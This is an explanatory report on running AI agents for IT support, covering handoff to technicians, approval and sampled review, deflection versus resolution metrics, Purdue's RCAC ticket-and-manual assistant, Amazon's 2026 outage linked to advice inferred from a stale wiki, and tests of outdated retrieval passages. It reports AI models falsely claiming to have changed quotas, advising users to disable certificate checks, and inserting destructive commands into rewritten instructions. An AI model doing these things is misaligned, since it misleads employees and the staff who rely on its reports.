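# Governing a generative-AI agent for IT support: handoff to people, review of its work and upkeep of its knowledge base

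## What an IT support agent does and where people oversee it

An IT support agent is software built on a large language model that answers employees' technical questions and, in some companies, also carries out fixes such as resetting a password, unlocking an account, granting access to a program or changing a laptop setting. The language model only generates text. Other software gives it company documents to work from and turns some of its output into commands to company systems. Support desk staff are often called agents too, but "technician" is a clearer word for them.

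### The support desk and its tiers

The older support desk tracked each request with a ticket, a record kept from the first report to closure. ITSM.tools' *Agentic AI in ITSM*, a trade article, lists the steps as submit, log, triage, escalate if needed, resolve and close. Most large desks divide their technicians into tiers. The first tier takes every new request and works largely from scripts and articles. Second-tier technicians know particular systems in more depth and take what the first tier cannot solve. The third tier consists of the engineers who build or run those systems. Each time a ticket moves up a tier, it joins another queue, so an employee with a difficult problem may wait far longer than the repair itself takes.

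Agents have moved into first-tier IT support. In February 2026 ServiceNow, a large seller of ticketing software, announced a Level 1 Service Desk AI Specialist. *ServiceNow Launches Autonomous Workforce and EmployeeWorks* (Stone, 2026) lists typical first-tier tasks for it: password resets, account unlocks, and WiFi and VPN problems. It passes whatever it cannot solve to a second- or third-tier technician, according to Techzine's *ServiceNow replaces people with AI specialists using Autonomous Workforce*. Zendesk followed in October with agents for IT, HR and workplace requests. According to *Zendesk launches AI agents for employee service tasks* (Salivio, 2026), these agents work out what an employee wants and start a workflow that an administrator has already built. This gives them much less freedom than the word "autonomous" suggests, which is probably a good thing.

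The extent of adoption is harder to establish because nearly every figure comes from a company with something to sell. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) and *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Help Net Security, 2026) both cover a survey that the vendor Riverbed published in October 2026. Ninety percent of companies wanted to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but they had automated only 19% of those operations. IT operations include servers and networks as well as the support desk, so the 19% is not a count of tickets. A few months earlier, another vendor, Ivanti, had asked 1,500 IT professionals what AI already did unattended. *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 47% said it restarted services and 46% said it applied patches or fixes.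 The two surveys are compatible, since Riverbed asked how much of the work AI does and Ivanti asked whether it does certain things at all. Together they suggest that many companies have let software act, mostly on a small part of the work.

Claims about jobs deserve more suspicion. ServiceNow's chief executive said in 2026 that AI had saved the company from having to hire 6,000 people that year. IT Pro's *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* noted that he did not explain the number, and that according to one report the company had added fewer than 3,000 people between 2024 and 2025.

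### One request from start to finish

Suppose that on a Sunday the network team at a mid-sized company replaces the certificate on its VPN gateway. A VPN, or virtual private network, is an encrypted connection that lets a laptop outside the office reach internal systems, and the certificate is a digital file that the gateway uses to prove its identity. Every laptop now needs a matching new file to trust the gateway. One accountant's laptop was off all weekend and missed the update. On Monday morning, she writes in the company chat from home that the VPN was fine on Friday but has stopped working.

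At intake, the agent takes the employee's name and device from her login, opens a ticket and assigns her request to a category. If the model classes her message as a password problem, every later step will be about passwords. The agent may also treat her request as an isolated case when thirty colleagues have reported the same fault since eight o'clock. A technician would probably notice that pattern.

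The agent next searches the knowledge base, because the model's training covered nothing about this company's gateway. The knowledge base contains the articles, manuals, wiki pages and past resolutions that the desk has collected. The usual search method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software has already cut the documents into passages and converted each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The passages and their embeddings form the index, the searchable copy of the knowledge base. The agent converts the accountant's question in the same way, finds the few passages whose numbers are closest to it, and puts their text into the model's input next to her question.

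A passage that closely matches a question in meaning may no longer be true. Last year's article on the old certificate, for example, may match her question better than Sunday's notice does. A more capable model does not solve this problem. Researchers used *τ-Banking*, a test built on an invented bank's customer support, to compare agents that received the right documents with agents that had to search for them. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports that noisy search results sharply lowered the performance of every agent in the comparison. Real tickets add to the difficulty because the evidence for a single ticket is often scattered across the employee's account, old tickets, system logs and documentation, as *ASTRA* (2026) notes.

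The model then writes an answer from the passages. Even with the right page, it can get this wrong by mixing Windows and Mac instructions or by filling a gap with something plausible. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *τ-Knowledge*, the paper that introduced the bank test. Their knowledge base had 698 documents, and the average task needed 18.6 of them and about nine and a half tool calls. The best agent completed 25.5% of tasks when it had to search. When agents were given the necessary documents directly, the best result was only 39.7%. These models were available in early 2026, and later ones may do considerably better. The accountant's problem is also much simpler, needing one article and perhaps two calls.

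Shi and colleagues also ran each task repeatedly and counted how often an agent succeeded four times out of four, a measure that matters more for a support desk. No agent did so on more than 13.4% of tasks. If every task had the same one-in-four chance of success, four successes in a row would happen about 0.4% of the time (0.255 to the fourth power), so agents must have done some tasks fairly dependably and others almost never. A company that can find out which of its own requests an agent handles dependably can give it those and leave the rest to people.

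If the agent is allowed to act, the model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its inputs, such as "install certificate" and the identifier of the accountant's laptop. Ordinary software, rather than the model, reads the call, checks whether the agent has permission, runs the function and returns the result as text for the model's next step. The model can produce a call with the wrong laptop or the wrong certificate, or produce no call at all. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes a simulated company in which an agent with the role of IT change engineer looked through its tools and retrieved the specifications of four of them, but never created the incident record that the task required. Agents later in the workflow depended on that record, so the whole task failed.

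After the call, the agent checks the result. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts Autonomous Workforce, EmployeeWorks automation tools* (2026) describes a ServiceNow demonstration in which the agent traced a failed VPN login to the worker's token (a one-time password), refreshed the token and confirmed the fix. A message that the certificate installed successfully shows only that the file is on the laptop, so a test connection is needed to confirm that the accountant can reach the payroll system, as she wanted.

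Finally, the agent either closes the ticket or hands it off, which means transferring the request to a technician along with what it has learnt so far. If the agent closes tickets after an hour of silence, it will close some while the employee is in a meeting. A technician who receives only the bare ticket has to start again. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language models also differ widely in how readily they escalate, and that these differences can't be predicted from model size. A wrongly closed ticket can do harm later, because past resolutions feed the knowledge base, and the next employee with a certificate fault may get the same bad fix.

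The six steps together are less reliable than each step alone. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed about 74% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a good check at the fifth step can catch a mistake made at the second, so the check is worth the effort.

### Answering and acting

An IT support agent that only answers questions can still cause harm, because employees do what it tells them. Companies often treat such an agent as safe and one that acts as risky. In IT Brew's *IT help desks face new challenges as workplaces go all-in on AI*, Saoud Khalifah, who runs the AI verification startup Ciphero, made the usual argument that the danger starts when an agent can write and change things as well as read them. This seems right as advice on permissions, but it is a poor guide to harm.

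Suppose this time that the accountant's agent has no access to her laptop. It finds an old troubleshooting page and tells her to switch off certificate checking in the VPN program. She does, the connection works, and from then on her laptop will trust any machine that poses as the company's gateway. If the agent had made the change itself, it would have had to use a tool, and the company could have put a policy engine in front of that tool. A policy engine is rule-based software that permits or blocks an action whatever the model's output. No such check applies when an employee follows instructions from a chat window. The command also runs with the employee's permissions, which are very broad for a database administrator, and the system log shows the employee's name.

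Employees can sometimes catch bad advice themselves. But they ask the support desk about things they do not understand, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Expertise may not remove this bias. In Ivanti's survey, 49% of the most advanced AI users in IT said they completely trusted AI output that influenced IT decisions.

Guiding a person is also harder for the agent than doing the job itself. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulated a phone company's customer support, with a second language model playing the customer. When the agent had to tell the customer which switches to use on their phone, instead of operating everything itself, its success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini. Both models date from spring 2025, and the size of the gap for current models is unknown,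 but an agent that guides still depends on someone else's reports of what is on the screen. A tool that can only install the current certificate may well be safer than a paragraph of instructions.

### Approval, watching and later review

A company can put a person before the action, beside the agent while it works, or after the session has ended.

Approval before action means that a technician must accept an answer or a change before it takes effect. It is the only one of these arrangements that can prevent a mistake outright, and 77% of the companies in Riverbed's survey hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. The reviewing work grows with every request. If the agent proposes 400 changes a day and a technician needs three minutes to check each one, the checks take 20 hours a day, the work of between two and three full-time people. The accountant has to queue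 for a repair that takes seconds, and at night she waits until morning. Tired reviewers then approve faster, and automation bias makes them more likely to accept the agent's mistakes. Khalifah advises keeping AI-written code changes small for the same reason, since nobody can properly review thousands of lines at once.

In live monitoring, a technician follows the agent's sessions as they happen and can interrupt them. The employee loses almost no time, and one technician can follow several sessions, but it is hard to stay attentive when nearly everything goes well. The agent can also work too fast for anyone to intervene, as in ITSM.tools' example of a repair across five systems in 800 milliseconds. Live monitoring therefore suits long jobs, or jobs in which the agent pauses at set points. It also requires a way to stop the agent, such as the kill switch that ServiceNow's chief executive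 has called for.

With review after the fact, people inspect a sample of finished sessions and correct the errors they find. This delays nobody, and the company chooses how much labour to use. But it doesn't prevent errors from reaching employees, and random samples are slow to reveal rare faults. Suppose the same desk reviews 20 of its 400 daily sessions (5%), and one session in 500 contains a serious error. Reviewers will take 25 days on average to find the first one, and by then about 20 employees will have experienced such an error. Sampling more heavily from risky actions and repeat complaints shortens that time considerably.

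Companies mix these according to how much damage an action could do. ITSM.tools recommends letting password resets run unattended and sending permission grants to a person. In Ivanti's survey, 55% said they would never rely on AI without human review for high-severity incidents. By that logic, the accountant's certificate doesn't require approval, because it affects one laptop and a technician can undo it, but pushing a certificate to every laptop in the company requires it.

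Some in the industry think that human checking cannot keep pace with agents at all. *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes ServiceNow's president of global customer operations as saying that some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so the remark is also a sales argument, though the number of approvals people would have to handle gives it some support. But 51% of the companies in Riverbed's survey admitted that they lacked enough oversight of how their agents perform, and a company in that position has little basis for deciding which approvals it can drop.

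### Deflection and resolution

To decide that, a company needs to know the agent's resolution rate, which is how often it solves the employee's problem. Vendors prefer to quote the deflection rate, which is how often the employee never contacted a technician, whether or not the problem was solved.

If 1,000 employees chat with the agent in a month and 700 of them never reach a technician, the dashboard shows 70% deflection. If 150 of those 700 gave up and borrowed a colleague's laptop, drove to the office or decided that the report could wait, the agent resolved at most 550 problems. The true number is lower, because some of those 550 employees will have received a fix that fails the next week. If the company then hides the button for reaching a technician and another 50 people give up, deflection rises to 75% even though the agent has solved no more problems.

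Vendors use the same term for different measures of an agent's success. ITSM.tools distinguishes between counting chats in which the AI sent any reply, employees who opened no new ticket within 24 hours, and requests that the agent fully resolved with no further contact within 72 hours. It estimates that true rates are 15 to 25% below the dashboard figure for most teams, but gives no source.

The published claims do not establish what share of requests agents resolve. According to Fortune (2026), the city of Raleigh reports 98% deflection on employee requests, and Docusign aims to resolve 90% of its IT tickets autonomously. The first figure measures contact with staff, and the second is a target. ServiceNow announced that its own agents were "handling" more than 90% of employees' IT requests, and that the new first-tier agent resolved its assigned cases 99% faster than people did. A handled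 request is not necessarily resolved, and the speed comparison leaves out the cases that the agent passed on. Techzine rightly asked how many there were.

Older figures from customer service show a wide gap between how many people use self-service and how often it fully resolves an issue. Gartner (2024), a research firm, surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that 73% used self-service at some point, while only 14% of issues were fully resolved there. Today's agents can do far more than the help pages and chatbots of that time. In a much-repeated forecast, Gartner predicts that agents will resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help by 2029. IT Pro's *Helping the helpdesk* quotes this forecast in an article on IT support, although it concerns customers, not a company's own staff.

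A support desk has to collect follow-up data to know its real resolution rate. In the accountant's case, the desk would run a test connection before closing the ticket, ask her a short question two or three days later, and record whether she or anyone else with the same fault came back.

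## How Purdue's assistant answers from manuals and past tickets

Purdue University's Rosen Center for Advanced Computing (RCAC) runs supercomputers for researchers and students, and it has built an assistant that tries to answer their questions before they file a ticket. *Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026) explains how the assistant works and reports a test on 400 past requests. Many of the users' problems, such as a full disk or a missing permission, would be familiar on any support desk. The assistant can only answer questions and can't change a quota or an account. When its answer doesn't help, it directs the user to the support desk.

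### What manuals and tickets each contain

Manuals describe a system as its operators designed it. RCAC's manual page *Storage Quota / Limits* explains how to check disk usage with `myquota`, that nobody can raise the limit on a home directory, and that a user who needs more scratch space (a separate storage area with its own limit) has to ask support. The page is authoritative, but a user whose job has just failed with an obscure error may not know that a full disk caused it. An old ticket can supply that link, because a technician has already worked it out for somebody else.

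Tickets also contain names, usernames and occasionally passwords. RCAC therefore doesn't let users search them and forbids sending their text to any outside service, so the assistant had to run on the university's own machines, with fairly small models. Tickets also go out of date, because staff update a manual page when a system changes but don't go back to correct old replies.

Barezi and colleagues excluded the oldest tickets because much of their content concerned retired hardware and manuals that no longer exist. These 19,714 tickets, from 2016 to 2023, outnumbered the 15,268 they used.

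Newer tickets can also become outdated when the commands for submitting jobs change. Users of Negishi, one of RCAC's supercomputer clusters, used to submit jobs to the shared standby queue with `sbatch -A standby`. According to RCAC's *Negishi Scheduler Modernization*, the command became `sbatch -A mygroup -q standby -p cpu`, and the system rejects any job that doesn't name both an account and a partition (a group of machines). RCAC's *Gilbreth Cluster Modernization* announces the same change for another cluster, where users must also request memory explicitly. The Bell cluster switched to new submission options in July 2025, and RCAC's *Bell Cluster Maintenance* (2025) warned that old job scripts would produce errors.

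Because of these changes, a reply that was correct in 2024 could now fail. Barezi and colleagues describe no step that checks old replies against the current systems, so the training material may well include commands that no longer work. RCAC also announced that it would decommission Bell on 31 October 2026, five days after the date on the paper.

### From conversation to training example

A raw ticket is an e-mail conversation full of greetings, signatures and quoted messages. After software stripped out most of this, the team used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to reduce each conversation to a question and a resolution. The model had to copy commands, file paths and error messages exactly, and leave the resolution empty if the conversation never reached a solution. This step removed 1,153 tickets without a solution. Another 783 produced no usable result after repeated attempts, which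 left 13,332 pairs of questions and resolutions.

Reading the conversation is safer than trusting the ticket's status. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, examined 2,211 ticket threads at Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputing centre and found that 18% of those marked complete had not been resolved. The resolution field can be just as unreliable. Mușetoiu (2026), in *RAGAL*, built an assistant for technicians at a Romanian government agency and discarded about 30% of the agency's resolved tickets as noise or stock phrases. Some tickets said only "solved" in that field, while the script that had fixed the problem was in a technician's note.

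A technician's reply can be a bad training example even when it solved the user's problem. In one of the Purdue replies, a technician tells a user that he has added them to the standby queue and "bumped your scratch quota to 200 GB." The team planned to fine-tune a model on such replies, which means adjusting it until its output resembles them. But the technician had raised the quota in another program before he replied, and the training text doesn't include that step. A model trained on it would learn to answer questions about scratch space with "I've bumped your quota", even though the quota had not changed.

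The team therefore had Gemma rewrite what staff had done as guidance for users. Going by RCAC's manual, a safe version of the quota reply would be to run `myquota`, move old files to the archive, and ask support for an increase if that isn't enough. Some unsafe replies remained, such as "The data depot should now be accessible", so the team added rules that searched for typical phrases. The rules removed 632 answers (4.7%) that claimed an action or reported a temporary state, such as a cluster being down for maintenance. They also removed some useful answers, which seems acceptable.

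Barezi and colleagues don't compare their model with one trained on the raw replies or report how many false claims it still makes, so it is unknown how much the rewriting helped. Rewriting can also introduce errors. When Mușetoiu asked a language model to condense groups of similar tickets into standard instructions, 23 of the 41 instructions contained destructive database commands that were not in any of the original tickets. He then changed the method so that software copied the commands from a real ticket and the model wrote only the explanation around them. Purdue relied on telling the model to preserve technical content, which is a weaker safeguard, and Barezi and colleagues report no human check of the rewritten answers.

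Masking identities took two passes. The first replaced e-mail addresses and the names of known submitters and technicians with placeholders. The second found another 4,557 identifying values, 3,773 of them usernames, even though the first had looked complete. Unlisted names may remain, which is one reason RCAC has not released the data or the model.

In the Romanian project, a test question made the assistant reproduce a technician's full name. The masking software also treated two common Romanian words as usernames and blanked them out everywhere, which damaged about 3,000 passages over eleven days before anyone noticed. Yet masking improved the assistant's answers overall, because the model could no longer copy a previous applicant's details into a new reply.

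A support desk can avoid much of this work by showing old tickets only to technicians. *FRAGATA* (Paramés-Estévez, Filloy-Montesino and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Galicia Supercomputing Center, where staff can now search over twenty years of tickets and open the originals. A technician who sees the date and the whole exchange can judge whether the fix still applies. However, users get a faster answer only if a technician is free.

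### Searching the manuals

Purdue's assistant consults the manuals through a separate tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation. Software copies 849 web pages and cuts them into 5,388 passages of up to 900 characters, each with its section heading. It keeps each block of commands whole. It then searches these passages in two ways.

The meaning search compares embeddings and can match "my disk is full" with a page about storage limits. It is weaker on exact terms. If a user asks about `myquota` on Bell, the cluster's name may dominate the embedding, and the search returns general pages about Bell. The word search handles exact terms better because it uses a formula called BM25, which scores a passage by how often the question's words occur in it, adjusted for the passage's length. Paramés-Estévez and colleagues combined the two searches for the same reason. On an office support desk, the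 word search would matter most for error codes and product names.

Each search supplies up to 40 candidates, and a second model, a cross-encoder, reorders them. A passage's embedding is computed before anyone asks a question, whereas the cross-encoder processes the question and the passage together and can detect how they relate. This is more accurate but much slower, so it is practical for 80 passages but not for 5,388.

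The software then moves passages to the bottom of the list if they are about clusters the user didn't mention. The team had first tried promoting passages about the cluster the user mentioned, but that pushed out general pages with the right answer. Finally, the software drops every passage below a relevance cut-off and gives the best six to the language model Llama 3.1. The model's instructions are to answer only from these passages, cite the pages, ask a question if the request is ambiguous, and point to human support if the passages are not enough.

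If no passage meets the cut-off, the tool replies that the manuals don't cover the question, without calling the language model, so the model can't invent an answer. This happened for 19 of the 400 test questions. The team had set the cut-off leniently, so that every question in a trial sample kept at least one passage. Many of the test questions concerned account or storage changes that no manual describes, so the manuals probably lacked a real answer for well over 19.

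The tool may also report a gap when the right page exists but the search missed it. At Argonne, Jiang and colleagues separate missing pages from failed searches by checking whether the retrieved passages were sufficient and, if not, whether a much wider search of the documents finds the answer. Among 684 exchanges that an earlier version of their software could not diagnose, the improved version attributed 150 to missing documentation and 147 to failed retrieval. These figures are approximate, since its labels matched the experts' on only 123 of 150 exchanges in a separate check. Even so, a desk that treated both kinds of failure as missing articles would spend about half of that effort writing pages it already has.

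### Combining two answers

The team compared two ways of using the tickets. One searched for the five most similar old tickets and gave them to Llama 3.1. The other fine-tuned an older model, Llama-3-8B, on 11,244 of the rewritten pairs. The fine-tuned model scored better, and the team used it in the assistant. The model gives short answers in the style of RCAC's staff, but it cites no ticket that a user could check. It is also harder to correct, because removing a stale reply means training the model again, whereas a technician can delete one from a search index in a minute.

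When a technical question arrives, the ticket-trained model and the manual search each produce an answer. Llama 3.1 then merges the two. Its rule is to follow the manual if they disagree on a concrete fact, such as a command, a path or a web address, and otherwise to combine the useful parts of both. Software then deletes any link that neither tool supplied. This stops invented web addresses, although a real page may still not support the sentence that cites it.

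The rule looks sensible. In the standby example, the ticket-trained model might offer the command from 2024, while the manual search might return the current one, which is what the user needs.

### The test on 400 tickets

Barezi and colleagues set aside 400 question-and-resolution pairs for the test and kept near-copies of those questions out of the training material. They compared the merged system with its two tools, the ticket search and the original Llama-3-8B, which had no access to Purdue's manuals or tickets. Two other language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Each judge was given the question, the rewritten staff resolution and one system's answer, but was not told which system had written it. The judges were to treat an answer as correct if it was consistent with the staff resolution, and to penalise invented commands and false claims to have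 taken an action.

| System | Correctness (mean) | Qwen's score | Gemma's score | Completeness | Helpfulness | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no Purdue material | 2.87 | 3.34 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 3.66 | 255 |
| Manual search | 2.78 | 3.18 | 2.38 | 2.81 | 3.24 | 154 |
| Ticket search | 2.86 | 3.15 | 2.58 | 3.11 | 3.42 | 184 |
| Ticket-trained model | 3.20 | 3.21 | 3.19 | 2.85 | 3.57 | 76 |
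| Merged system | 2.66 | 3.00 | 2.32 | 2.63 | 3.20 | 112 |
| Ideal choice between the two tools | 3.41 | 3.49 | 3.33 | 2.99 | 3.68 | 98 |

The ticket-trained model has the highest average correctness score of the real systems, at 3.20, but that lead comes almost entirely from Gemma's scores. Qwen's scores show no clear difference between the ticket-trained model and either search tool, and are slightly higher for the original model. Qwen also gave higher scores in general, rating 38% of all answers 4 or 5 for correctness, compared with Gemma's 16%.

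Gemma may have favoured the ticket-trained model because its answers resembled Gemma's own writing, a possibility missing from the paper's list of limitations. The team chose judges from model families that had written none of the competing answers. However, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had extracted the ticket pairs, and Gemma 3 had rewritten the resolutions. The ticket-trained model had therefore learnt to imitate text that Gemma wrote, and Gemma then compared its answers with more text of the same kind. Barezi and colleagues cite research showing that language models favour their own writing. This doesn't prove that Gemma's scores are biased, but it is a good reason to give more weight to Qwen's, which provide only weak support for training on tickets.

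The helpfulness scores are also odd, because the highest score of any real system went to the original model, which had no information specific to RCAC. Its answers were also the longest. Across the test, longer answers tended to score higher on completeness and, more weakly, on helpfulness, even though the judges had instructions not to treat length as a merit. Neither judge could run commands to check whether they worked.

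Both judges rated the merged system the least correct. The two tools could have complemented each other, because the ticket-trained model was better by at least a full point on 144 questions and the search of the manuals was on 44. Merging their answers lost this advantage. Where the ticket-trained model was clearly better, its answers averaged 3.95 and the merged ones 2.68. On 30% of all questions, the merged answer scored at least half a point below the worse of the two answers it combined.

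The rule of precedence partly explains this. It was meant for single facts but affected the whole answer. For 78% of the 387 questions that reached the tools, the merged answer was closer in wording to the manual search's answer. The rule can't be the only cause, because merging also lowered scores where the two answers were about equally good.

Barezi and colleagues calculated the 3.41 figure by taking, for each question, whichever tool's answer the judges had already rated more correct. No real system made these choices, and the researchers acknowledge that the figure overstates what one could achieve. If two answers are equally good and their scores vary a little by chance, picking the higher score every time still raises the average.

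The team then tried to build a real selector. They tested a small statistical model that used the question's wording and features of the two answers. It chose the ticket-trained model 94% of the time and scored 3.19, no better than using that model alone. When Llama 3.1 made the choice instead, the score was 3.08. The team asked Llama twice about each question, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and it made the same choice both times for only 51% of questions.

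Barezi and colleagues conclude that the safest option for now is to show the ticket-trained answer, with the manual's answer beside it as a cited second opinion. That is doubtful for commands, because many users will run the first one they see, and the ticket-trained answer is more likely to be out of date. They also suggest checking each answer's commands against the cluster named in the question, and such a check should probably come first.

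The test is a poor way to settle whether manuals should take precedence, because it grades answers against old replies. Suppose that one of the 400 tickets dates from 2024 and its resolution contains `sbatch -A standby`. An answer with the current command could lose points for differing from that resolution, while an answer with the outdated command would match it. The paper doesn't report how many of the 400 resolutions still work. The team also split the tickets at random rather than by date, so the model could learn from tickets filed after the ones in the test. Training on tickets up to a certain month and testing on later ones would have been closer to real use, where every question is newer than the training material.

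### Checks that do not rely on old replies

Some faults are easy to test for without a reference answer. Mușetoiu used 21 real questions with 27 conditions that software can check, such as whether the assistant cites a source, says when it has no answer, or declines to present old ticket data as live information. A support desk could add a condition that the assistant never claims to have changed a quota. These checks are a weak test of whether the rest of an answer is right, but they catch the most dangerous failures with little effort and can be rerun after every change to the system.

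Support staff also need to know how much results vary between runs of the same system. In the Argonne experiments, running the same system again changed about a quarter of its individual responses, even when the overall rate hardly moved. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare every proposed change with a repeat run of the unchanged system. The fall from 3.20 to 2.66 at Purdue is probably too large to be due to this variation, but smaller differences could be.

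The Purdue results do not yet include human ratings. RCAC's support staff are rating a sample of the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and will say whether they would send each one to the user. They should recognise a command that no longer works, which both judge models would accept. At Argonne, staff approve every drafted ticket reply before it is sent, while Purdue's assistant answers users directly.

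No one has yet reported what happened to people who used the Purdue assistant. The paper doesn't measure how many problems the assistant solved or how many tickets it prevented, and it could score high on correctness while doing little of either. Many of the reference answers concern changes that only staff can make, so the right answer is often to ask support, and the user still files a ticket. RCAC could find out more by following up with users a few days later, as any support desk has to do to learn its resolution rate.

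## Amazon's 2026 incident and advice drawn from an outdated wiki

Amazon says that outdated documentation, which is also a risk with Purdue's old tickets, contributed to one of its outages. In March 2026, the company reviewed several recent failures of its shopping site. In one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer worked on the systems behind the site, not on a support desk, but an employee who asks an IT support agent for help is in a similar position. She also gets an answer assembled from company pages and acts on it with her own permissions.

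### Two accounts of the outages

On Tuesday 10 March, Amazon's retail engineers met to discuss the outages. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that the reference to AI-assisted changes was missing from the later one.

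NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives figures for two of the outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March, it lost 6.3 million orders. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for these systems, responded with what he called "controlled friction". For 90 days, engineers who changed any of about 335 critical systems would have to get two people to review their work, document the change in an internal approval tool and pass automated checks.

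On its corporate site, Amazon disputed much of the coverage. It said that only one of the outages involved AI tools, that the cause of that outage was "unrelated to AI", and that none of the outages involved AI-written code. By its account, its systems had let an engineer's error spread further than it should have. Amazon also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

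The 90-day rules are consistent with Amazon's denial. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* says the extra reviews apply to critical code changes in general, so Amazon could impose them without having a rule specific to AI. An engineer who used an AI tool on one of those systems would still need the extra approvals, so the denial is narrow. However, Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, cites a report that Treadwell planned to make junior and mid-level engineers get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon directly contradicts this, saying they don't need that approval. Treadwell may have proposed the rule and dropped it, but the published accounts don't settle this.

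Amazon's claim about the cause is harder to accept as worded. Weak containment explains why the error did so much damage, but not why the engineer made it, which Amazon's own account partly attributes to the AI tool's bad advice. Amazon does have a point about putting containment first, because engineers make mistakes for many reasons and a system that limits the damage protects against all of them. An engineer who had read the wiki directly might have made the same mistake, but would have had a chance to notice the page's age.

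No published source connects the wiki advice to the six-hour outage of 5 March, when customers couldn't check out or see prices, though many accounts do. The headline of Roytburg's article makes this connection, as does Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, which also presents the disputed senior reviews as fact. NDTV reports that the internal documents attributed the 5 March outage to a change that someone had deployed without the formal approval process, and it links Amazon's AI assistant, Q, to the outage of 2 March. If only one outage involved AI tools, as Amazon says, the wiki incident more likely happened on 2 March. Amazon has not confirmed this or published the wiki page, the engineer's question or the tool's answer.

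### How a stale page becomes a confident answer

It is therefore impossible to say exactly how Amazon's tool went wrong, but stale content, meaning content that was once correct but no longer is, can produce a bad answer in several ordinary ways. The example of the accountant whose VPN stopped working after a weekend certificate change can illustrate them.

Suppose her company's knowledge base contains two versions of the article on installing the VPN certificate. The April 2025 version, "VPN stopped working?", tells employees to open the VPN program, choose Settings and then Certificates, and import `vpn-2025.pem`. In October 2026 the network team published the new version as a separate page, "Gateway certificate rotation", and nobody removed the old one. The new page tells employees to install `vpn-2026.pem` from the company's software portal.

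The accountant writes, "My VPN worked on Friday and has stopped working." The agent usually compares the embeddings of her message and of each passage by cosine similarity. If **q** is the list of numbers for the question and **p** the list for the passage, the score is **q**·**p** / (|**q**||**p**|). It approaches 1 as the two lists point in the same direction. The scores here are invented, but the pattern is realistic:

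| Passage | Last edited | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "VPN stopped working?" | April 2025 | 0.84 |
| "Gateway certificate rotation" | October 2026 | 0.79 |
| "Office Wi-Fi problems" | June 2026 | 0.66 |

The old article ranks first because its writer used the same words employees use, while the network team wrote in jargon. The formula doesn't account for a passage's date or whether it is true. Even if the team had kept the old wording and changed only the file name, the two versions would have had nearly the same embedding, and their order would have depended on small, incidental differences in wording.

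If the agent uses only the top passage, it will tell the accountant to install a certificate that no longer works. If it uses the top two, the language model has to choose between them, often without the information it needs, because the date or a banner marking the page as obsolete may be in a passage that the search didn't return.

The model may also combine the two pages. The new article sends employees to the software portal, but the accountant is at home and can't reach the portal without the VPN. The article doesn't cover this case, so the model fills the gap from the old page and tells her to import `vpn-2026.pem` through Settings and Certificates. That instruction sounds reasonable, but it would fail if the current VPN program no longer had a Certificates menu. Neither page contains the instruction she received. Amazon used the word "inferred", so its wiki may not have stated the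 bad advice explicitly either.

The agent then adds genuine links to both pages, and each page supports part of the answer. The links show only where the material came from, but to the accountant, a company wiki address looks like a sign that somebody has checked the advice.

The agent can keep using an old page after someone deletes it, because it searches the index, which is a copy. If software rebuilds the index every Sunday night and a technician deletes the page on Monday morning, the agent can go on using it for almost a week. Some indexing software looks only for new and changed pages, so a deleted page can stay in the index until someone notices. Corrections also don't reach the agent until the software updates the index. This delay does the most harm just after a system change, when the old instructions have stopped working and the most employees are asking for new ones.

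### What one outdated passage does to an answer

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm an outdated passage does when the correct one is also available. The team compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model then turned each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. The team used 10,000 of the resulting 96,124 questions for its tests.

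A language model graded each response as perfect, missing (the tested model responded that it didn't know) or harmful (incorrect or misleading). In one experiment, the tested model received a passage with the current answer and two distracting passages on a similar subject that didn't contain the answer. In another, it also received one outdated passage.

| Model | Perfect, no outdated passage | Perfect, one outdated passage | Harmful, no outdated passage | Harmful, one outdated passage |
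|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

A single outdated passage more than tripled the rate of harmful answers for every model. An outdated passage is much more dangerous than an irrelevant one because it looks like an answer to the question. Input length doesn't explain the increase, since raising the number of distracting passages from two to six lowered the largest model's share of perfect answers by less than half a percentage point.

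The models also had help that many support agents lack: their instructions included the current date, the date each document was last modified, and a direction to prioritize the most current information. They still made the errors in the table, so adding "prefer the latest source" to an agent's instructions is not enough.

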